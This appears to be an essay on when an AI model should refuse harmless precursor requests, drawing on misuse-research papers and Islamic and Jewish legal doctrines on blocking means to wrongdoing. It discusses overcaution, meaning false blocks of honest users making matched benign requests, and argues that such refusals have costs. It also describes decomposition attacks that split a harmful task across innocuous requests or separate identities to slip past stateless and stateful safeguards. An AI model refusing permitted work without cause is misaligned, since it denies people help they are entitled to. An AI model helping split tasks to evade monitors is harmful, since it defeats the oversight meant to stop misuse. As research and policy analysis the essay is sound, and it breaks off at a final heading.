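# Refusing harmless precursor requests because of where they lead

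## What a harmless precursor request is and why refusing it needs a reason

A precursor request is one whose answer is harmless alone but could serve as a step towards a harm. Suppose an AI model (a program such as Claude or ChatGPT that answers written requests) receives separate requests for a template for a notice in the style of a bank's letters, a script that sends mail to many addresses at once, and a list of retirement homes from public directories. A credit union might need the template when it moves a branch, a choir might need the script to announce its concerts, and a daughter might need the list to find a place for her father. Together, the three answers could also help a fraudster send false bank notices to old people. Hardly anyone thinks the model should help with the fraud, but it is harder to decide how the model should respond to each request when nothing in it shows what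 it is for.

The problem is much older than AI. Islamic, Jewish and Catholic jurists have ruled on lawful acts that make someone else's wrongdoing possible, criminal courts decide how early in a plan the state may intervene, and governments restrict chemicals that factories and farms use every day. In all these settings, most people affected by a restriction have done nothing wrong and lose something because of it, so whoever imposes it needs a reason.

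### Terms

The fraud is a split task, meaning a harmful task divided into requests that each look acceptable. Research papers call this decomposition. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives two real cases. In one, people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models to write cover letters and interview answers. In the other, a person set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The Las Vegas case is a weaker example than it looks, because a search engine would probably have answered all three questions, so the model probably made little difference.

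The name for that difference is uplift: how much an answer raises a wrongdoer's chance of success over what they could manage without it. Brown and colleagues measure it by subtraction. Take a set $T$ of harmful tasks. Let $r_{\text{attack}}(T)$ be the share that an attacker completes by drawing on a strong model with safeguards, and $r_{\text{weak}}(T)$ the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes when asked directly. Then

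$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

If the weak model already completes 60 tasks in 100 and the attacker completes 65 with the strong one, the uplift is five percentage points, however alarming the tasks sound. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a task as split only if the attacker's own model cannot finish it without the guarded service. The fraud would probably fail that condition, since tutorials and templates exist for every part of it.

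All three requests are dual use, meaning that what they ask for has both legitimate and harmful uses. The same is true of a kitchen knife, so the label alone does little to show whether a request should be refused. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a paper on models that decline to help people get around unjust rules, applies a narrower test, which is whether someone could take the knowledge in a helpful answer and use it to do harm in a completely different setting. Knowledge of how to defeat alarms meets that test, but a choir's mailing script hardly does.

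Even specialists need a category for requests that are neither clearly benign nor clearly high-risk. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts selected 150 requests for computer-security help: 50 benign, 50 high-risk and 50 ambiguous. In the ambiguous ones, the help could serve legitimate or harmful ends, or the request doesn't say who authorised the work or what the target is. The experts kept a request only when all three agreed on its category, so ordinary requests are probably harder to classify than these.

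A matched benign request is a request for the same help as a harmful one, made by someone who will not misuse it. The choir's message and the fraudster's may be identical. If the provider refuses a legitimate request like the choir's, or hands it to a weaker model, that is a false block. Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 matched benign requests to compare with 91 harmful tasks, and they count false blocks on these requests separately from false blocks on unrelated traffic. The separation matters because a safeguard that rarely blocks requests for recipes or homework help may still block many matched benign requests.

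A stateless safeguard judges each request alone, so it cannot tell the choir from the fraudster. Sun and colleagues point out that reading the request more cleverly does not help, because the difference lies outside the request. A stateful monitor judges a request together with earlier ones, so it can react when the template, the script and the list all go to one account. But it can also group requests wrongly. It misses the pattern if the fraudster's requests end up in separate histories, and it finds a false pattern if it lumps unrelated people together. Even a correct grouping can mislead, because somebody who teaches people in retirement homes to recognise bank scams might well ask for all three things in an afternoon.

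### Two justifications for refusing

A provider can defend a refusal by arguing that this particular person is heading for harm. It can also argue that requests of this kind lead to harm so often, or to harm so grave, that it should refuse everyone who makes them. People switch between these defences without noticing, although the two need different evidence.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, uses both. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife if a user asks, but refuse if the user asks how to whittle one to kill a sister. The woodwork is the same, but the second request includes evidence that the user intends harm. The document also tells Claude to withhold content that would give real help to people seeking to make biological weapons, even when the user probably wants it for a legitimate purpose such as vaccine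 research.

The personal justification is the easier one to defend morally. In *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, a review of a book on criminalisation by Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, Ferzan (2013) imagines a man who buys burglar's tools to get into the home of someone he means to kill. He can still change his mind, so Ferzan thinks it problematic to punish him on a prediction. Stopping him is easier to justify, because he has shown his intention and acted on it, and has no standing to complain if others take it seriously. Withholding help is about the mildest way to stop someone, so if the provider really knows that the person asking for the mailing script plans a fraud, there is little reason to supply it.

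Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, say that nobody can in general deduce a user's true intent from the request alone. They also show that the user's stated purpose is a poor substitute. Three leading models refused a request with one preamble and complied when a different preamble introduced exactly the same actions. A policy of refusing only when users state bad intentions will mostly catch careless users.

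The general justification needs no evidence about the sender, so it suits a stateless safeguard. Any decision about a text then applies to everyone who sends it. Anthropic makes this point explicitly and suggests that Claude imagine the same message arriving from 1,000 different users and choose the best answer to all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could cause harm with the answer. Claude can do other tasks even if most senders mean ill, because the harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large.

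Criminal-law theory has nearly the same division. *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (Duff and Marshall, 2015) separates two principles that writers since John Stuart Mill have treated as one. The Harmful Conduct Principle gives good reason to criminalise conduct that wrongfully causes harm to others or creates a danger of it. The Harm Prevention Principle gives good reason to criminalise conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm, whether or not each instance of the conduct is dangerous. The paper's example is the fixed alcohol limit for drivers. Some drivers know, perhaps from tests, that they drive safely above the limit. Such a driver endangers nobody, so the first principle gives no reason to convict her, but the second may if a fixed limit prevents enough crashes. The choir is in roughly the same position as this driver, except that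 she knowingly broke a rule and the choir only asked for a script.

*The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* argues that a ban of this second sort is unfair. In the paper, a remote harm is conduct that is harmless except that it encourages some independent person to commit a crime. Its example is passive begging, which defenders of order in some cities would forbid on the theory that beggars signal to criminals that a street is unpoliced. Such a ban punishes beggars for consequences they didn't intend and that depend on other people's choices. The objection is weaker against a refusal, because the refused user gets no criminal record and can often go to another supplier. But the choir still goes without its script because of what strangers might do, and the provider ought at least to be able to show that refusing choirs prevents some fraud. The general justification also doesn't license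 suspicion of the person refused. When Claude declines a request that is almost always benign, Anthropic asks it to do so without judgement and to acknowledge that this user is probably not malicious.

### Five considerations

The strength of either justification in a given case depends on five considerations: the probability of harm, its gravity, how many steps and free choices lie between the answer and the harm, whether the help is available elsewhere, and the burden on innocent people. Most of these appear in fields that otherwise have little in common. According to Ferzan, Simester and von Hirsch begin with the likelihood and gravity of the eventual harm and weigh them against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty. Claude's constitution lists probability, severity, breadth, what difference Claude's help makes and whether Claude is the proximate cause. Neither list specifies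 how much each item counts, so weighing them also requires a formula.

Probability means the share of people making the request who go on to do harm with the answer. Providers rarely know this share because they seldom learn what happened after a request. Linder and colleagues use a proxy, how often legitimate users make such a request, because they think an unusual request is more likely to be malicious. The proxy is crude, since plenty of honest work is unusual, but it correctly suggests a low probability in the fraud example, where all three requests are common. If one in 10,000 people who ask for a bank-style notice intends fraud, refusing everyone blocks 9,999 legitimate users for every fraudster it hinders.

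A low probability of harm can still justify refusal when the harm is grave enough, and gravity depends on more than the size of the loss. Anthropic counts how many people the harm reaches and whether anyone can reverse it. Linder and colleagues add how quickly it arrives and how likely someone is to detect it in time. Losing one's savings to a false bank notice is a disaster for the victim, but the harm is bounded, and banks can sometimes recover the money. An engineered disease has neither of these limits, so one malicious sender in a million may be too many for a request that could help create such a disease, but is plainly no reason to refuse a mailing script.

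The fraudster who has the template, the script and the list still has to write a convincing lie, send it, find someone who believes it and collect the money. Each step may fail, which lowers the probability of harm, and each may also affect how responsible the helper is. A good estimate of the probability already includes the chance of failure, so that chance shouldn't be counted again. On responsibility, Duff and Marshall take the case of someone who leaves a gun and ammunition in a car, from which a thief may steal them and shoot somebody. On a strict view, the thief's free choice means the owner isn't responsible for the harm. On another, citizens have some duty to consider what their conduct makes easy for others, though Duff and Marshall concede that people will disagree about how far the duty goes. Anthropic takes a middle position. It says that a locksmith who breaks into a house is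 more culpable than one who taught a lockpicking class to the burglar, even if both behaved wrongly.

Refusing a request achieves less when the user can easily get the same help elsewhere. The list of retirement homes is assumed to be public, so refusing to provide it delays the fraudster by only a few minutes. Linder and colleagues observe that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, and that the capable attackers behind much of the risk can find, adapt or develop the tools they need. If so, a refusal may least hinder the people a provider most wants to stop. However, availability elsewhere does not fully justify helping, since every supplier could use the others as an excuse. Anthropic treats availability as relevant but still wants Claude to hesitate over giving step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases, even if the user could get them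 elsewhere.

The harm to innocent people is the easiest to overlook, because a refused user usually just leaves. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, states that real-time safeguards may block or limit certain outputs, and some of the users affected will have asked for good reasons. The company's constitution says that Claude should never see an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. In cybersecurity, a defender who asks a model to check code for weaknesses makes the same request as an intruder, and wrongly blocking the defender can leave a weakness in place for the intruder to find.

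### What each kind of evidence can show

Reasoned rulings by courts and religious jurists show which considerations people found decisive when they had to settle a concrete case and justify the decision, but they are not evidence that forbidding the step prevented anything. Natural experiments provide better evidence of prevention. When a government restricts a chemical on a known date, researchers can compare the harm before and after, provided they can rule out the effects of other changes at the time. A theorem can establish what no safeguard of a certain kind could ever do, including safeguards that nobody has built yet. Sun and colleagues do this for services that cannot link a wrongdoer's several identities, though how closely a real service fits the assumptions is a separate question. Controlled tests let researchers isolate a cause. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 questions and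 kept about one in a hundred, choosing those that strong models without strict safeguards agreed on, a guarded model refused and weak models got wrong, so that an attacker's success on them would reflect the guarded model's help. But answering a multiple-choice biology question is much easier than building a weapon, and no such test measures how many people would try to build one. The record of deployed systems concerns real wrongdoers. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathered scattered rules on deception into one section after the company had seen state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. That record includes only the misuse that the company detected and chose to publish, and the cases it missed may look quite different.

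## Islamic law on blocking lawful means to a forbidden end

In Islamic law, the principle of sadd al-dhara'i', or "blocking the means", holds that a lawful act should sometimes become unlawful because of what it leads to. Jurists have argued for more than a thousand years over when it should. The Maliki and Hanbali schools, two of the four main schools of Sunni law, treat the principle as fundamental. Shamsuddin (2024), in *Statistical Evaluation of Conduciveness in Sadd al-Dharāʾiʿ*, reports that the Shafi'i and Hanafi schools do not recognise it as a separate principle but reach some rulings in its spirit, and that the Zahiri school rejects it.

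To support this doctrine, jurists cite Qur'an 6:108, which tells Muslims not to curse the gods that other people worship, in case those people curse God in return. *The Tenth Source*, an English account of this part of Maliki theory, explains that cursing an idol can be forbidden even when a Muslim does it out of sincere devotion. The harm comes entirely from someone else, who hears the insult and chooses to answer with a worse one. Another verse, 2:104, tells Muslims to stop addressing Muhammad with the word *ra'ina*, which opponents had turned into abuse, and to say *undhurna* instead. Because they had a substitute, this prohibition hardly burdened them. Reports of Muhammad's rulings add cases about money. For example, a lender may not accept a gift from a borrower unless he counts it towards the debt, because the gift could be a hidden payment for more time.

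Ibn al-Qayyim, a 14th-century Hanbali jurist, thought it self-defeating to forbid an end and allow the means. He argued that a king who forbids his soldiers something and then permits every path to it contradicts himself, and that a doctor who wants to end an illness also forbids whatever causes it. This explains why a lawgiver would block some means, but a jurist can't use it to decide which ones, because almost any act could lead to some wrong. Ibn al-Qayyim collected about 99 traditions in support of the principle, but they don't cover most acts, and the schools disagree about how far jurists may extend the principle on their own judgement.

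The same reasoning applies to good ends. Under fath al-dhara'i', "opening the means", a step towards a duty becomes a duty itself, so a Muslim who must attend Friday prayer must also set out for it. Trades that a society cannot do without are a collective obligation, so enough people must practise them. Sometimes a good end makes an unlawful step lawful. Paying an enemy strengthens him, but Muslims may do it to ransom captives, because leaving them in captivity is worse. A jurist must therefore consider the good an act may lead to as well as the harm.

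### Al-Qarafi's classes and al-Shatibi's grades

Al-Qarafi, a 13th-century Maliki jurist, sorted means to forbidden ends by whether scholars agreed about blocking them. Scholars all block digging wells in public roads, where people will fall in, and poisoning food. They all allow growing grapes, although somebody may turn the grapes into wine. They disagree about credit sales, which some traders use to disguise loans at interest. Al-Qarafi concluded that Malikis block more means than other jurists do, but that all jurists block some.

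These classes show where jurists agree but don't explain why. Al-Shatibi, a Maliki jurist in 14th-century Granada, came closer to an explanation by grading means according to how likely they are to cause harm. Where harm is certain, the act is unlawful. His example is a well dug next to the door of a dark house, so that anyone who enters must fall in, and the digger is liable for the injury. Where harm is probable, as when a merchant sells weapons during a civil war or grapes to a winemaker, the act is also unlawful, because jurists can rarely be certain about the future and so treat a strong probability as knowledge. Where harm is rare, as with a well dug where nobody would normally fall in, the act stays lawful, because hardly anything useful is free of risk. The fourth grade covers acts, such as credit sales, that often lead to harm but not often enough to make it probable in a given case.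 This is the only grade on which Malik and al-Shafi'i, the founders of two of the schools, seriously disagreed.

Al-Shatibi gave no figures, but in modern terms a probable harm follows more than about half the time, and a frequent harm follows often but less than half the time.

The grape example shows how much the grade depends on what a supplier knows. A farmer who sells grapes to a winemaker supplies the same fruit as one who sells them in a market, but he knows what will probably happen to it. Maliki and Hanbali scholars forbid the sale to the winemaker, according to *Theory and Application of Sadd al-Dhara’i‘ (Blocking the Means) in Shafi‘iyya School* (Salleh, Kashim and colleagues, 2019).

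Al-Shatibi's grades don't reflect how bad the harm is, so a bruise and a massacre of equal likelihood fall in the same grade. Shamsuddin cites al-Burhani, a modern scholar who considers the danger of the result as well as its frequency. Ibn Taymiyya, Ibn al-Qayyim's teacher, went further and would block even a means that only occasionally leads to something forbidden, unless a greater benefit offsets it, so a means in the rare grade would not be automatically safe.

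### The double sale

The credit sale that divided the schools consists of two contracts. A merchant sells a customer some cloth for ten dirhams, payable in a month. Before the month is up, he buys the same cloth back for five dirhams in cash. The cloth is now where it started. The customer has five dirhams and owes ten, so the merchant has in effect lent five at an interest rate of

$$\frac{10-5}{5} = 100\%$$

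for a month or less. Islamic law forbids *riba*, or usury, but selling on credit is lawful and so is buying for cash at a lower price. The wrong appears only when someone reads the two contracts together, as it does when a bank customer splits a large deposit to avoid a reporting rule. Al-Qarafi noted that sales of this family were said to raise a thousand questions on which Malik stood apart.

Malik voids the arrangement, and *The Tenth Source* gives three reasons for his view. First, many such sales end in usury in practice, and he favors precaution because preventing harm takes priority over gaining benefits. Second, the general lawfulness of trade conflicts with the duty not to injure others, and he thinks the duty should prevail once injuries are numerous. Third, he has precedents, since Muhammad forbade several things, such as the debtor's gift, that often lead to wrong even though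 the wrong is not probable in each case.

Al-Shafi'i upholds both contracts. Salleh and colleagues quote him as holding that only something in a contract can invalidate it, not anything that comes before or after it, nor suspicion or custom. People can judge what is apparent, but only God knows what is hidden. In *Does the Shafi'i school use Sadd al-Dharia' as a source of law?*, a modern answer from within the school, Carr argues more strongly that the fear that something lawful will lead to something unlawful is conjecture, which is not proof.

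The argument from conjecture works well against a blanket ban. If 30 of every 100 credit sales followed by a resale disguise a loan, a judge who voids them all voids 70 honest ones, and any single pair of sales is more likely to be honest than not. But the judge in the example knows more than the general frequency. The same two people made both contracts, and the customer gave up the cloth for half the price he still owes, which few people who really wanted cloth would do. The price gap may therefore be enough to raise the harm in this case from frequent to probable, and al-Shafi'i's defenders concede that a probable harm can void a contract. The inference would be much weaker if the customer had torn the cloth before reselling it for nine dirhams.

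Al-Shafi'i can answer this because his objection is only partly about the strength of the evidence. In the passage Carr quotes, he rejects judging people against appearances even when there is some indication of what they intend. Salleh and colleagues suggest a practical motive, since jurists can write clear rules about offers and acceptances but not about hidden purposes. Traders then know that a properly made contract will stand, but anyone who learns the form can lend at interest. Al-Shatibi, though a Maliki, defended al-Shafi'i against the charge of permitting usury. On his reading, al-Shafi'i thought the disguised loan sinful and only declined to convict people whose purpose was unclear, which leaves enforcement to the merchant's conscience, and that may be weak.

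Malik's first reason is too broad. If preventing harm always came before gaining benefits, the Malikis would have to uproot the vineyards, since wine is a common result of growing grapes. They don't, because people need grapes. His position is easier to defend on the ground that the ban does little harm, since hardly anyone has an honest need to buy cloth on credit and sell it back at half price within the month, and a customer who regrets the purchase can ask the merchant to cancel it. The precedents help Malik less than they seem to, because al-Shafi'i can obey every one of them and still deny that a jurist may add to them.

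Malik's school sometimes burdened honest people more heavily. According to al-Qarafi, it makes porters who carry food liable for losses, to deter them from taking it. An honest porter may therefore have to pay for grain he didn't take, though he can keep working. Al-Shafi'i again disagreed, but he did block means in other cases. In his own writings he forbade owners to withhold surplus water, because this would keep others from the pasture that God had left open to all. Carr nevertheless says that al-Shafi'i's school doesn't use the principle as a source of law, while Salleh and colleagues conclude that he accepted it in a limited and indirect form, a disagreement that is partly about terminology.

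### Results and intentions

In most of these rulings, the jurist considers what the act leads to, regardless of what the person intended. A devout Muslim who curses an idol has a good intention, which God will take into account, but the act is forbidden because of the reply it provokes. A trader who cuts prices to hurt a rival has a bad intention and may be sinning, but no court can stop him, because customers gain from the lower price. *The Tenth Source* explains this difference on the grounds that law in this world exists for people's welfare, while God judges motives in the next. This reasoning is close to the general justification for refusing a precursor request, since the ruling requires no evidence about the individual.

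Intention still matters in some cases. Al-Shatibi discusses a man who pursues his own benefit in a way also meant to injure someone else. If he could get the same benefit harmlessly, choosing the harmful way shows that he only wants to do harm, and the act is forbidden. Ibn al-Qayyim gives intention a larger place. The means he blocks include a marriage that a man contracts only so that, once he divorces the woman, she can lawfully return to a former husband. Such a marriage is wrong only because of its purpose, since the ceremony is the same as any other.

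Islamic law sometimes permits an act even when there is reason to suspect the person doing it. The Maliki jurist Ibn al-'Arabi argued that a guardian may buy property from the orphan in his care, despite the obvious opportunity for fraud, because God expressly gave guardians this trust in a verse adding that He knows the corrupt from the honest. Ibn al-'Arabi would therefore not let a jurist forbid the purchase on suspicion alone.

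### Resolution 92

In April 1995, jurists meeting in Abu Dhabi tried to state the doctrine's limits in about a page. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Sad Dharai (Blocking Means to Evil)* (1995), Resolution 92 of a body within what was then the Organization of the Islamic Conference, defines the doctrine as prohibiting something otherwise permissible that may be used for corruption or forbidden acts. That definition alone would make grapes unlawful, because they can be made into wine, so the limits have to come from the tests that follow.

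Under these tests a means stays lawful if it rarely leads to evil, or if benefit is more likely than harm. It becomes unlawful if it leads to evil certainly or in most cases, or if the likely harm outweighs the benefit. The academy also distinguishes a means, which can lead to evil without anyone planning it, from a trick, which requires deliberate intention. Two people who agree on the resale before the first sale are using a trick, while a customer who later needs cash and innocently sells the cloth back has only used a suspect means.

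The resolution adds a weighing of harm against benefit that al-Shatibi's four grades lack, but its tests can conflict. Suppose a lawful act goes wrong once in a thousand times and then kills hundreds of people. It rarely leads to evil, so it meets the condition for permission. If those deaths outweigh the total benefit of the other 999 cases, it arguably also meets the condition for prohibition, and the academy doesn't say which condition takes priority. The academy also leaves the double sale unsettled, because it says jurists disagree about means that look sound but often serve a forbidden purpose. Malik could still defend his ruling by weighing harm against benefit, since such a sale has so little legitimate benefit.

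### When caution goes too far

A doctrine that can forbid lawful acts because of what might follow can be used to forbid almost anything. One alleged example of overuse is Saudi Arabia's treatment of women drivers. No law banned women from driving, but the authorities did not issue them licences, and Alaoudh (2018), in *State-Sponsored Fatwas in Saudi Arabia*, counts more than thirty years of official religious opinions against women driving. Whitaker (2010), in *Saudis debate women drivers*, identified blocking the means as the religious argument, on the theory that driving would expose women to sexual harassment. Emirates 24/7 reported that in 2013 more than 100 Saudi scholars described a longer chain of consequences, in which a woman who drives would take off her face veil to see the road, spend more time away from home and show her face to men at checkpoints, and society would become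 corrupt.

King Salman ended the ban in September 2017 with an order that used the doctrine's grades of probability. He wrote that most of the kingdom's Council of Senior Scholars considered women's driving lawful in principle, and that the remaining objections rested on blocking possible means to harm that reached neither certainty nor predominant probability (Arabic text in المالكي, 2017). He asked for legal and religious safeguards against even these doubtful harms. Defenders of the doctrine can fairly say that the ban did not meet the doctrine's own standard of probability.

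It had failed that test for thirty years, though, and the order contains no new evidence about harassment or anything else. Alaoudh argues that the change was political and that the council drafted an opinion, never published, to give the king's decision a legal basis. The state arrested Alaoudh's father, a cleric, that same month, so his account is not neutral, but the timing supports it. The council said, according to Arab News' *Letting women drive in Saudi Arabia ‘does not conflict with Shariah’* (2017), that its earlier opinions concerned virtues and vices and never driving itself, which it called an absolute right. If so, scholars helped withhold an absolute right for decades based on a forecast they never had to prove. Jordan's official fatwa office, the General Iftaa' Department, reached the opposite result from the same scripture. Its *Regarding Women Driving Cars* (2025) refers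 to opinions published in 2010 that allow women to drive, and treats mobility as a right that Islamic law protects.

One reply to the charge of overuse is that jurists should apply the doctrine more carefully. Shamsuddin cites a 2012 warning from Egypt's fatwa office that too much blocking leads people to give up permitted and even obligatory acts. Salleh and colleagues make a similar point about the Taliban, who invoked the doctrine when they blew up the giant Buddha statues in Afghanistan in 2001. The paper cites Qur'an 6:108, the verse on which the doctrine rests, against the destruction because it provoked hostility towards Muslims around the world.

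Another option is to restrict an act without banning it. After crowding killed pilgrims at Mecca, Saudi Arabia limited their number and gave priority to people who had never made the pilgrimage. Salleh and colleagues count this as blocking the means, although the pilgrimage is a religious duty. The case for this limit is much stronger than the case for banning women from driving, because the deaths had already happened and people who had not yet made the pilgrimage could still do so.

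Jurists mostly estimate by judgement how often an act leads to harm. Shamsuddin proposes that they collect data and test the correlation, which would be just as useful to a company sorting requests to an AI model, but his proposal is still only a framework. Data would have helped with the claim about harassment, since researchers could have studied the experience of women drivers in other countries. It would have done less to settle the rest of the 2013 statement, because the scholars counted a policeman being able to see a woman's face as part of the harm, and by that definition harm was almost certain.

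## Jewish and Catholic rules on enabling another person's wrongdoing

Islamic jurists who forbid an otherwise permissible act because of where it may lead mostly ask how likely it is to end in harm, while Jewish jurists usually start by asking whether the wrongdoer needed the help. The Jewish rule, lifnei iver, comes from Leviticus 19:14, which forbids putting a stumbling block before the blind. Early rabbis extended it to giving bad advice to someone who lacks information and to helping someone sin. The second extension needs some defence, because a person who sins on purpose knows what he is doing. According to *Responsibility for Facilitating Sin*, a lesson from the Israeli religious academy Yeshivat Har Etzion, the 12th-century jurist Maimonides answered that such a person's greedy desire blinds him to the right way.

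### The two sides of the river

The main discussion is in Avodah Zarah, the part of the Babylonian Talmud (a record of rabbinic debate completed around the sixth century) that deals with idolatry. Jews could not trade with idolaters in the three days before a pagan festival, and the rabbis considered two possible reasons. The idolater might make a profit and thank his god for it, or he might sacrifice the animal he had bought, so that the seller had put a stumbling block in front of him. The two reasons give different results if the idolater already owns an animal. Selling him another is still forbidden if the concern is his profit, but not if the concern is the stumbling block, because he can sacrifice without the Jew's animal.

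The second explanation seemed to conflict with Rabbi Natan's teaching that nobody may hold out a cup of wine to a nazirite, a person who has vowed not to drink it. A nazirite can usually pick up the cup himself, yet the helper is guilty. The rabbis replied that Rabbi Natan meant two people on opposite sides of a river. Fuchsberg Center's *Avodah Zarah, Daf Vav, Part 2* explains that they found support in his wording, because he spoke of holding out the cup rather than giving it. On this reading, a helper breaks the biblical law only if the wrongdoer could not have got the thing without him. My Jewish Learning's *Avodah Zarah 6* points out that the rabbis never said which explanation of the festival rule was right, but later jurists adopted the river test.

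The test treats uplift as all or nothing, which is easy to apply when the wine is within the nazirite's reach but harder when he would have to walk to a shop. It also doesn't cover a wrong that may never happen. Din Online's *Lifnei Iver* (2013) discusses Rav Huna, who tore up expensive clothes in front of his son to see whether the son would lose his temper. The medieval commentator Rashi thought Rav Huna would have broken the rule only if his son had spoken disrespectfully. Maimonides, however, wrote that anyone who lends money without witnesses breaks the rule, apparently even if the borrower repays. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Nature of Lifnei Iver* traces such disagreements to two ideas of what the helper does wrong. One is that he takes part in somebody else's sin, so he is guilty only if the sin happens. The other is that he creates a hazard, which makes him guilty even if nobody sins.

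When the wrongdoer could have managed alone, jurists disagree about whether a lesser, rabbinic ban on assisting a sinner applies instead. The dispute goes back to two comments in Tosafot, a set of medieval glosses on the Talmud. One allows a Jew to hand forbidden food to a Jewish idolater who could reach it himself. The other concerns a poor man in the street who breaks the Sabbath by passing his basket to a householder indoors. If the poor man is a fellow Jew, the householder may not take the basket, even though the poor man could easily put it down inside without help.

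Yeshivat Har Etzion's "You Shall Not Place a Stumbling Block Before the Blind" (2) sets out several ways to deal with the conflict. The Rema, a 16th-century Polish authority, treated the comments as two opinions and reported that people usually followed the lenient one. The Shakh, a later commentator, thought the lesser ban covered helping fellow Jews, but not gentiles or Jewish heretics. The Ritva, a medieval Spanish jurist, applied it only when the person makes his intention to sin explicit. The Ketav Sofer, a 19th-century Hungarian rabbi, applied it only to help given during the sin. On similar reasoning, the Netziv, who headed an academy in what is now Belarus, let a Jewish butcher sell non-kosher meat to Jews who did not keep the dietary laws, because they could buy it elsewhere and would eat it later.

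Under the Ketav Sofer's version, the lesser ban applies to very few suppliers, since nearly all of them sell before the wrong is committed. The Ritva's version covers more. In one of his readings of another passage, he even applied the ban to an owner who entrusts animals to a shepherd suspected of grazing on other people's land, although the shepherd has animals of his own and hasn't trespassed yet.

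### Ploughs, jars and a ploughing cow

The most detailed Jewish rules about suppliers concern farming. Every seventh year, farmers in the land of Israel had to stop working their fields and treat whatever grew there as ownerless. Some farmers ignored this, so the rabbis had to decide what a craftsman could still sell them. Sefaria's *Mishnah Sheviit 5:1* translates their rulings from the Mishnah, a law collection from about 200 CE. During the seventh year a craftsman may not sell a plough, a yoke, a winnowing fan or a pickaxe, but he may sell a hand sickle, a scythe or a cart. The principle is that he may sell a tool only if it has some use that is permitted that year.

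A farmer may use a plough in the other six years and might want to buy one early, but the Mishnah makes no exception for him. The Jerusalem Talmud limits the rule to buyers suspected of breaking the seventh-year laws. In Sefaria's edition of that discussion, a seller who doesn't know how observant the buyer is may sell to him.

Quantity can also be evidence. A potter may sell one customer five oil jars and fifteen wine jars, about as many as a person would fill with ownerless produce. A customer who wants forty is probably harvesting a field as if he owned it. The limit is based on what honest customers need, whereas a modern limit on chemical sales may have to be based on how much is dangerous. The limit applies only to selling jars, since the Mishnah lets people bring in more produce than this. Rabbis later asked whether a customer could buy wine jars and fill them with oil, and answered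 that people could tell the two kinds apart. The potter may sell larger numbers to gentiles and to Jews abroad.

The schools of Shammai and Hillel, two groups of early rabbis, disagreed about selling a ploughing cow. The Shammaites forbade it, while the Hillelites allowed it because the buyer might slaughter the cow for meat. That reason is weak, since the Jerusalem Talmud itself observes that people do not usually slaughter ploughing cattle. A note in the same edition adds that an ox trained to plough normally cost much more than one sold for meat, so a buyer who pays the higher price probably means to plough. Al-Shatibi, who treated a strong probability of harm as knowledge, would presumably have sided with the Shammaites. Yet later law followed the Hillelites, and Rav Ashi turned their ruling into a general principle, which Hadran's *Avodah Zarah 15* translates as assigning an innocent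 motive wherever possible.

The Hillelites also let a seller lend a measuring vessel to a man he knows has a threshing floor, and change coins for a man he knows has workers to pay. But he may do none of this if the customer says he wants the thing for forbidden work. A seller can therefore ignore strong circumstantial evidence but must act on a plain statement. This keeps trade going and spares tradesmen from investigating their neighbours.

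The rabbis knew that a buyer could hide his purpose. Some idolaters sacrificed white roosters, so a merchant could sell a white rooster to someone who asked for a rooster, but not to someone who asked for a white one. According to Hadran's *Avodah Zarah 14*, Rav Ashi then asked about a customer who wants a damaged white rooster. Idolaters did not sacrifice damaged birds, so he may be honest, or he may expect the merchant to have only sound ones and sell him one of those. The rabbis left the case undecided. They also considered a man who says he wants wheat for idol worship, perhaps because he wrongly thinks this will please the seller. They ruled that the seller must refuse, since the man might be telling the truth. In the Mishnah on Sefaria, Rabbi Yehuda said the merchant could cut off one of a white rooster's toes before selling it, which made the bird unfit for sacrifice but still fit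 to eat.

Jewish jurists also consider the harm that refusing can do. To keep peace between neighbours, the Mishnah allows a woman to lend a sieve or an oven to a neighbour suspected of breaking the seventh-year laws, although she may not sift the flour with her. The Chazon Ish, a 20th-century authority quoted by Din Online, argued that strictness in doubtful cases would put stumbling blocks in people's way, because it would stop acts of kindness and breed hatred, which is also a sin. He thought the sages had been right to be strict when help would certainly lead to sin and lenient when it might not. Ziring's *Responsibility for Facilitating Sin* reports that Nahmanides, a 13th-century Spanish jurist, allowed leniency in doubtful cases only if refusing would also threaten peaceful relations.

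### Indian iron

The rabbis were more cautious about weapons. The Mishnah forbids selling gentiles bears, lions or anything else that can injure the public, and a related text forbids selling them weapons or sharpening the ones they have. Rav Adda bar Ahava extended this to blocks of iron, because smiths make weapons from them. Somebody objected that smiths could make weapons from hoes and axes too, so by the same reasoning, nobody could sell those either. Rav Zevid answered that the ruling covered only Indian iron, which Sefaria's translation describes as a superior metal used only for weapons.

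As the objection shows, a ban on any material that someone could turn into a weapon would cover almost all metal and leave farmers without tools. Rav Zevid answered by limiting the ban to Indian iron, a grade with no ordinary use, much as the plough had no lawful use in the seventh year. His answer depends on what the iron is used for, so if a toolmaker began to make better axes from it, the reason for singling it out would disappear.

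A debate about shields extended the argument to food. If selling a shield is wrong because it protects an enemy in wartime, then selling him wheat and barley should be wrong too, since soldiers need food. Rav agreed, saying that Jews would have to stop selling grain to gentiles if they could do so without making enemies. Since they could not, the ban went no further than shields. The rabbis eventually followed a different opinion and allowed shields as well.

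By Rav Ashi's time Jews were selling even weapons, and he explained that the buyers were Persians, "who protect us". Later law kept this exception, which depends on the buyer rather than the metal. According to OU Torah's *170. Hazardous Materials*, a summary of Maimonides' code, Jews who have a pact with the people around them may sell weapons to the king's soldiers, who defend everybody. But nobody could sell weapons to a Jewish bandit, even one who only stole, because he might use them to escape when caught.

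### Suppliers of suppliers and decrees upon decrees

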